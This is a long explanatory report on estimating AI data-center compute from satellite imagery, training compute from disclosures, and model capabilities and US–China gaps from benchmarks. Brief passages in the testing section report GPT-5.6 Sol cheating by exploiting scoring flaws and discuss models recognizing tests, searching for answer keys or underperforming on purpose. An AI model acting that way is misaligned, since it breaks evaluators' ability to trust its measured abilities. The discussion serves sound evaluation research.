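Huawei's campus at Horinger, in northern China, shows what the method can do in a more secretive country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) relies on satellite images, the cooling model, company disclosures and estimates of which chips were available. Builders started clearing land in October 2023. The later history comes mostly from small details in sharp images:

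| Image date | What it showed | Estimated compute in use |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with colored streaks on some cooling fans | 19,000 H100e |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapor over Building 1; no vapor over Building 4, and a crane above it | 19,000 H100e |
| 12 May 2026 | Colored streaks on Building 4's fans, and cars parked in front | 41,000 H100e |
| 18 August 2026 | Colored streaks on Building 5's fans | 81,000 H100e |

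Spinning fans leave colored streaks in satellite images because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, and the blades move in between. Vapor means warm, damp air is leaving a tower, and parked cars mean people have come to work. These signs can only place a start date between two images. Building 4 probably reached full operation between 5 March and 12 May, but the estimate rises on the date of the second image. Moving fans also don't show how many chips are running, and a test of the cooling system would produce the same streaks.

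The three working buildings have an estimated IT power of 170 MW and perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second at peak. Dividing by the speed of an H100 gives about 81,000 H100e. The estimate assumes some 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so the 910Cs supply nearly all of the total.

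Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is the largest AI data center by compute that Epoch AI knows of, with about 1,112,000 H100e. Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's compute but 18% of its IT power, so it gets only about 40% as much compute per megawatt. Xataka cites a similar estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's.

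Horinger's total also depends on how full the buildings are. Epoch AI multiplies their capacity by 76%, the reported share of occupied racks (the cabinets that hold servers) in the wider Horinger New Area. Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than that. If every rack were in use, the campus would have about 107,000 H100e, still a tenth of Colossus 2's total.

Other visible equipment gives a rough check on the power estimated from cooling. The cooling could support 286 MW, including a fourth building that was still being fitted out. Xataka reports that the substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW. The cooling estimate is between these two figures, so a large error in either direction is unlikely.

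Epoch AI also projects growth to about 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when it expects Building 6 to open. It based that date on how long two earlier projects took, including other buildings on the campus. The projection depends on assumptions about Huawei's construction speed and chip supply, so it is much less certain than the count for August 2026.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that means between about 120 and 240 MW. By that measure, about 19 of the 96 sites should fall outside their ranges. Where there was a separate estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. Product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two, because the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how its operator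 runs it.

The H100e figures have more sources of error because they also depend on the chip type and how many racks are full. Errors at different sites partly cancel in a total, but a mistake in a shared assumption, such as the 1.14 for IT overhead, shifts every site's estimate in the same direction.

Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors than miscounting it. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and their model estimated 1.5 GW. The mistake was noticeable because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat. A similar mistake that produced a plausible estimate could stay in the database for a long time.

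Several kinds of evidence reduce that risk. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of the power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and uses 147 MW. Some of these estimates come from Epoch AI's own models, so they are not fully independent.

Forecasts of future capacity have been less accurate. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus to pass 1 GW of total power in May 2026. In late November 2026, Prometheus had less IT power than the fifth-largest site, which had 473 MW. The same forecast put Colossus 2 at 1.4 million H100e in 2026, about a quarter more than it had by late November.

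### How much of the world's compute the map covers

The 13 sites in the first version of the database held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered, which Epoch AI estimated as roughly 15%. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported more than 60 sites and 27% of deployed compute for July 2026. By 16 September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and 44%. Most of this 17-point rise probably came from researchers adding sites that were already running, because construction alone can't explain so large a rise in about two months while the world total was also growing.

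On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracked held 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the compute at known sites and the world total are both uncertain, and moderate errors in each can combine into a large error in the share. Suppose the best estimate is 46 units at known sites out of 100 worldwide. If the sites really held 55 units and the world only 70, the share would be 79%. If they held 37 and the world had 123, it would be 30%.

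Chips that have been sold but not yet installed also complicate the ratio. If the world's stock of chips doubles every nine months and each chip takes three months to install, about a fifth of all chips sold so far are not yet running. An observer who knew every working data center would therefore find only about 80% of the chips in the sales figures. When calculating coverage of deployed compute, analysts should leave these chips out of the world total, and the result will depend on the delay they assume.

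Much of the missing compute may be in older or smaller buildings. With some exceptions, the database includes only data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so AI chips in older buildings count toward the world total but not the known part. CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says* gives Cleanview's count of more than 1,300 operating data centers in the United States, of which about 100 use at least 100 MW at peak. Most of the others do ordinary computing, but fifty AI sites of 20 MW each would together use as much power as Colossus 2, and journalists would be much less likely to write about them.

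Large American sites are the easiest to track because reporters and local residents notice them, county offices publish their permits, and their cooling yards are big enough to measure from space. Epoch AI's database still consists mostly of American sites, although Epoch accepts smaller ones abroad to balance it. In other countries the documents may not be online, and without them an analyst has little evidence until buildings go up.

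Liang reported that only three of the 60 largest sites were in China. Weaker chips and export controls could explain the low number, but so could the difficulty of finding Chinese sites from outside. Horinger and a larger campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, together have about 204,000 H100e, or 11% of the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria's count implies are in China. The rest must be in other Chinese data centers, and outsiders have located little of it.

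### Free guides and paid models

In its imagery guide, the Federation of American Scientists explains how to recognize the parts of a data center and follow its construction, from site clearing through foundations, steel and roofing to the installation of cooling. It leaves the calculation of power to Epoch AI. One of its more useful suggestions is to look at images taken before the roof goes on, when the layout of the foundations can show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

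According to the guide, satellite images are better for tracking construction than operation, because once a site opens, the visible activity may be little more than cars in the parking lot. The streaked fans at Horinger show that an analyst with sharp enough images can tell whether a building is running, though not necessarily how hard.

SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to track data centers, but it sells its model to companies, which use it for forecasting, business intelligence and following construction. Outsiders can't inspect the model, so they can't tell whether it is more accurate than the free estimates or covers more sites. Epoch AI publishes its formulas and calculations, so readers can see that Horinger's total includes a 76% occupancy rate for the wider area.

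Companies that sell their data sometimes publish some of their findings. Cleanview, for example, revealed that Amazon planned a 7.65 GW gas power plant for a data center campus in West Texas. Amazon confirmed the plan in a statement within days.

### What the pictures leave out

Satellite images don't show who rents the computers in a data center. OpenAI and Anthropic lease compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns, but satellite images could not have shown that. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes the chips at the larger Inner Mongolian campus as only "possibly" ByteDance's. This is a serious gap for an observer trying to work out which developer is ahead, because the lease determines which company can use the chips.

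Analysts also can't tell from images whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Average power use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, and neither kind of work has a known visual signature. VNET, the operator at Ulanqab, has said the campus handles training, but this is the company's own claim.

The cooling method doesn't work at all on some buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Amazon chose the design for ordinary business reasons, and an owner who wanted to hide a data center would have further options. Thermal images may reveal such buildings by their heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite SatVu launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels,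 and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones.

Finally, a finished building may be mostly empty. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai had powered up a 1 GW data center that used only Chinese chips, at a location its source did not disclose. Each chip at Horinger accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power, so a full 1 GW site would need roughly 480,000 to 660,000 such chips, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. Huawei shipped about 812,000 in the previous year. Filling the site would have taken most of those chips, so it is probably far from full, and an image of it would mainly show how much its owner hopes to install.

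## Estimating the computation behind a trained model

Analysts estimate the size of a training run from what its developer has published, because satellite images don't show whether a data center is training a model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two direct methods. An analyst can count the operations training required, or multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. Developers seldom publish enough to do both, but DeepSeek did for its open-weight model V3 in December 2024, so that run is a good test of the methods.

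### Counting the operations

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the chips multiply and add about once per parameter, which makes two operations. They then work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimation* therefore gives this rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

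The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would make the total 18 times too high. The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

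### Multiplying chips by time

The other method needs no details of the model:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% typical for large training runs. It prefers to count operations when it can, because that avoids guessing the utilization.

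DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 54 days. Utilization is the counted number of operations divided by the number those chips could have done in that time at peak speed. The choice of peak speed affects the result, because the chip handles 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones and DeepSeek used a mixture of formats. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, give the H800's peak speed in both formats. They also write that the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, which would make the H800's 8-bit peak higher than the figure they use.

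| Peak speed assumed for one H800, operations per second | Maximum for the whole run | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 9.89 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 35% |
| 1.513 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit, Denain and Wu) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 23% |
| 1.979 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit, same as an H100) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 17% |

An analyst who knew only the chip-hours could have estimated the computation fairly accurately. Multiplying them by the chip's peak 16-bit speed and a utilization of 30 to 50% gives between 2.8 × 10²⁴ and 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the counted total. But using the H100's peak 8-bit speed and a utilization of 40% gives 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the counted total.

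DeepSeek's engineers explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that the links between H800s in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for H100s. They avoided splitting individual calculations across chips during training because the slower links made that inefficient. Denain and Wu account for the slower links by assuming 15 to 35% utilization on H800s.

### What the published figure leaves out

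DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours covers pre-training, 119,000 hours spent teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 hours of post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

That figure excludes earlier research and the experiments that DeepSeek ran to choose the model's design and data. It would also exclude abandoned attempts, though DeepSeek reported that the final run never had to return to an earlier saved version. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, whose training doesn't appear in the table of costs. Because the figure describes one run on 2,048 chips, it can't settle the dispute over which chips DeepSeek owned.

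Denain and Wu estimated how much companies spend on the excluded work. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind the companies' released models, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
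|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

If DeepSeek's share was between 9.6% and 22.6%, the research computing behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, since three companies are a small sample and the error bars on each are wide. The shares are also based on spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations because experiments use chips less efficiently.

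### When the developer publishes nothing

For most closed models, outsiders do not know how many tokens or chip-hours were used in training. They can sometimes estimate the computation from what a developer says about cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Without even that, Epoch AI can infer the computation from benchmark scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. It does this in four steps:

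1. Collect the scores of models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute.
3. Read off the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score.
4. Take the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested the method by holding back models with known compute and estimating that compute as if it were unknown. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, it gave 4.6 times the true figure.

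Errors like the one for DeepSeek-V2 are likely when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, because a model that gets more out of each operation looks like one trained with more operations. Epoch AI tries to limit these errors by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This works only if the unknown model is about as efficient as those in the comparison, so it can fail when a developer has made an unpublished advance in efficiency, a case outsiders would particularly like to detect.

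### How Epoch AI labels its confidence

Epoch AI gives each estimate in its model database one of three labels, each representing a 90% interval. The last column below converts these intervals into time, using Epoch AI's finding that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year.

| Label | True value lies within a factor of | Typical evidence | Equivalent growth at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
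| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the total, or everything except utilization | 8 months |
| Likely | 10 | An important detail is missing, such as the number format | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 26 months |

A "speculative" estimate could therefore be too imprecise to distinguish one year's largest training run from the largest of two years earlier. Epoch AI uses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as its example of this label. It estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on secondhand reports of the hardware and how long it ran. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the upper end is above the estimate for Grok 4. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because each label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and amount of training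 data), and for GPT-4 that may not be compute.

Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 also rests on incomplete evidence. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It started from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, relying largely on public statements by xAI that it called "often vague". The FLOP and H100-hour estimates match only if the chips ran at about 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the range that Epoch AI calls typical. Either xAI ran its chips unusually efficiently, perhaps by using 8-bit numbers, or one of the two estimates is somewhat off.

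### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

Each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to stay on the trend.

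The explanation is a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. They then learned to improve models with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would once have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be trained with $20 million and $2 million.

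OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that would have taken too long while competitors were ahead in coding. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more computing than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An observer who saw only the final training runs would have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back on computing.

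Post-training also makes a run harder to measure from outside. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own practice answers, and the developer discards many of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more, so the total depends on how many tokens the model generated and how many the developer kept. Developers rarely publish either number. Counting chip-hours doesn't solve the problem, because chips work less efficiently when generating text. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilization for this stage in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix.

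Developers may disclose how much their compute grew without disclosing the starting amount. xAI said that it used 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. If reinforcement learning for Grok 3 used 2% as much compute as its pre-training, reinforcement learning for Grok 4 would have used 20% as much as Grok 3's pre-training. If the Grok 3 figure was 10%, reinforcement learning for Grok 4 would have used as much compute as all of Grok 3's pre-training.

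The definition of the total is also unsettled. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger model's.

### Less disclosure

All these methods depend on what developers publish, and developers have been publishing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Nine of the questions concern compute, such as the amount used in the final run, the total including experiments, and the type and number of chips. Training compute was one of the topics companies disclosed least about.

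Part of the fall in the average may come from the index itself, since the 2025 edition changed the questions, as Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, points out. Much of the earlier rise from 37 to 58 also came from companies publishing new information in reports requested for the index. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025, though it still had one of the three highest scores.

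The gaps are largest at the companies that matter most for tracking the frontier. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a threshold that the European Union's AI Act uses to decide which models need closer regulation. It labelled nine of the estimates "high-precision", none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It gave no number for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could not tell whether another 22 models were above the threshold.

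In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, so it had apparently published no larger estimate for any closed model from 2026. If the fivefold annual growth had continued, the largest run by then would have been about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The lack of a larger estimate is not evidence that growth stopped, since a developer could have finished a run of that size without releasing enough information for outsiders to estimate it.

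Stock exchange listings may force developers to disclose some of the missing information. Denain and Wu call listing documents their best source on research spending, and in March 2026 they hoped that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would disclose more when they went public. Epoch AI has also started to estimate the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and running their models (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). This capacity is easier to observe than the computation behind a single model, and estimating it avoids having to decide which operations belong to which model.

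### Training compute as a sign of progress

The largest training run and the best model often belong to different companies. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, but Epoch AI found that most leading models had used less than three times as much as GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded that level without clearly beating its rivals. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

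Estimates that come from benchmark scores are not separate evidence of progress, because they are the scores converted into FLOP. An analyst who plotted them against the same scores would find a close relationship that the method had created. Epoch AI marks such estimates in its database so that researchers can leave them out.

Compute figures are useful for setting limits, because a developer can't train a model with more operations than its chips can perform. Huawei's Horinger campus, which has an estimated equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, would need about seven months to match the computation used to train Grok 4 if all its chips worked on one run at the 35% utilization DeepSeek achieved. An analyst can use this kind of limit to reject a claim about a model's size even when the developer has published nothing. It is a much weaker limit on ability, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many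 tasks with a smaller final training run.

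## Testing released models

Outsiders have to test a model to learn what it can do, and they can start as soon as its developer sells access or publishes its parameters. They usually use benchmarks. Each benchmark covers a narrow set of skills, so trackers run many and combine the scores.

### From many scores to one number

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), borrows its method from school exams. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI (2026) treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ:

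probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In item response theory, a computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Because the fit also estimates how hard each task is, testers can compare models that took partly different tests.

CAISI then rescales θ so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a lead that multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93% of the time.

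The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same idea, but it works from a model's overall score on each benchmark and also estimates how sharply those scores rise with capability. The scale puts GPT-5 at 150. In spring 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159.4, with an interval of 155.8 to 167.5. In September, it gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

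Artificial Analysis publishes an index on a different scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 65 points in late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Any single number, such as an average across tests, hides differences between skills. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly above the 90.9% of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

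### METR's time horizon

An index score has no meaning outside its own scale. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. METR produces it in four steps:

1. Collect tasks, mostly in software, and measure or estimate how long each takes a skilled person.
2. Have the AI agent attempt each task several times.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
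4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model's 50% horizon is two hours and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. It would succeed on a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes, because its odds of success at that length are four to one. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

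The index and the horizon use different tests, so agreement between them is useful evidence. Epoch AI found that progress on both sped up in 2024, by 90% on the ECI in April but by 40% on METR's measure in October.

### Where the measurements fail

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some attempts. An agent cheats when, for example, it exploits a flaw in the scoring program and leaves the task undone. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

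METR had said in May that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the curve has few failures to fit, so a handful of attempts can move the 50% point a long way. The safest reading of the June result is that the horizon was probably above ten hours, by an amount METR's tasks could not measure.

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of interactive puzzles, using two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the puzzle. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. The higher score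 is better evidence of what Astra can do for a customer who has those features, but it is weak evidence that Astra is ahead, since rivals might also gain from software built around them.

Smaller choices in how a model is tested also affect its scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that the model's developer, Z.ai, recommends. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and limits on generated text.

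**Saturation.** Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a benchmark can't separate them. On 58 problems from a 2025 Stanford mathematics contest, CAISI measured 97.8% for GLM-5.2 and 95.0% for Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview, a difference of less than two problems. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80.1%, nearly twice GLM-5.2's result. An index that gave heavy weight to old mathematics tests would make the two models look much closer than they are. New benchmarks also saturate quickly. FrontierMath's hardest tier, which Epoch AI introduced in 2025, was saturated by September 2026. Errors in the questions can also distort scores near the top, since a model can't get full marks if some official answers are wrong.

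**Leaked questions.** Developers train models on internet text, which includes many public benchmarks and their answers. A model may therefore reproduce a memorized solution to a problem it could not have solved. Testers guard against this by using questions they never publish. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, five points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It was 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and 17 behind on a mostly private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The wider gaps are consistent with leakage but don't prove it, because the private tests are also harder and measure different skills. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench to find out, because published questions could end up in training data.

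**Recognized tests.** A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. It could search for the answer key, or do worse on purpose if it had learned that high scores bring restrictions. Cheating usually leaves traces in the transcript, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says that CAISI has built AI tools that search transcripts for cheating. Deliberate underperformance is harder to find, because the transcript can look like that of a model that can't do the task. So a low score is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high score earned without cheating.

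### How far behind are Chinese models?

Comparisons between American and Chinese models run into all of these problems at once. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) contrasted Stanford's AI Index, which suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage, with former White House adviser David Sacks, who put the lead at six to nine months. The main measured estimates are closer together than that:

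| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models on the ECI, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all skills, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all skills, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills, June 2026 | about 4 months |
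| UK AI Security Institute | Two Chinese models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The two GLM-5.2 figures come from release dates. CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June.

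The choice of tests accounts for the largest disagreement over how far V4 Pro trails American models. It was about as capable as American models that were two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but on CAISI's set it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set before it saw the results, so it did not pick tests on which V4 Pro did badly. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro and came out about eight months after GPT-5, which implies that the American frontier rose by roughly 50 to 60 points a month. The 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score is therefore equivalent to about half a month, compared with the six-month difference caused by the choice of tests.

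The same thing happened with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, which chose its own tests, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. By September the model had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

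The apparent size of the gap also depends on the unit. Epoch AI puts it at 8 points on the ECI and at four months, although the frontier takes almost seven months to rise 8 points at its average rate. Both figures can be right because closed models advance in jumps. An open-weight model released soon after a jump is many points behind a frontier that was at its level only a few months earlier.

Percentages are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It compared a DeepSeek model's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark with Anthropic's best score of 83.4. Measured by points lost, however, DeepSeek lost 14% more than Anthropic (18.9 versus 16.6). In November the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index scored 47 to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, a gap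 of 28%. Newer American models explain some of the difference between the October and November gaps, and Artificial Analysis had also revised its index, but most of the difference probably comes from comparing different tests.

An average score on cyber skills can hide the ability that matters most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and awards points for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the most capable American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

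The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest models completed it in six and seven out of ten. Kimi K3 is far less reliable, but an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success. The simulated network had no defenders, so the models would probably succeed less often against a real company.

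All these estimates compare models by release date, which favors Chinese developers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If an American company holds a model back for two months and a Chinese rival releases its own immediately, a six-month gap between releases means the Chinese model was finished about eight months after the American one.

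The better-controlled comparisons put Chinese models four to eight months behind in 2026, with the smaller figures coming mostly from cyber tests and from averages of open-weight models. Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, argues in ChinaTalk that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, and that people still believe China is catching up because they also count other things, such as its electricity supply and number of engineers. That may explain some of the public argument, but not why the measured gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023. Given that range, a forecast that assumes a constant lag could be wrong by most of a year.

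### What government testers get

CAISI and the British institute, UK AISI, run many of the same benchmarks as private trackers, but companies and other agencies give them things private testers seldom get.

One advantage of government testing is earlier access to models. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements under which developers let CAISI test models before release. It said CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Private testers such as METR and ARC Prize also get early access to some models, but only by invitation.

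Government testers can also use versions of models with fewer restrictions. American companies add filters to their models that block dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters off, although the models could still refuse requests because of their training. A private tester who uses the public version can't easily tell whether a low cyber score reflects weak ability or blocked requests. Comparing the public version of an American model with an unfiltered Chinese model would understate the gap between them.

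Governments have no such advantage with open-weight models. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the parameters from the website Hugging Face, ran them on its own rented servers and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. Anyone who can pay for the computers could do the same. They could also remove the model's trained refusals, which CAISI did not do.

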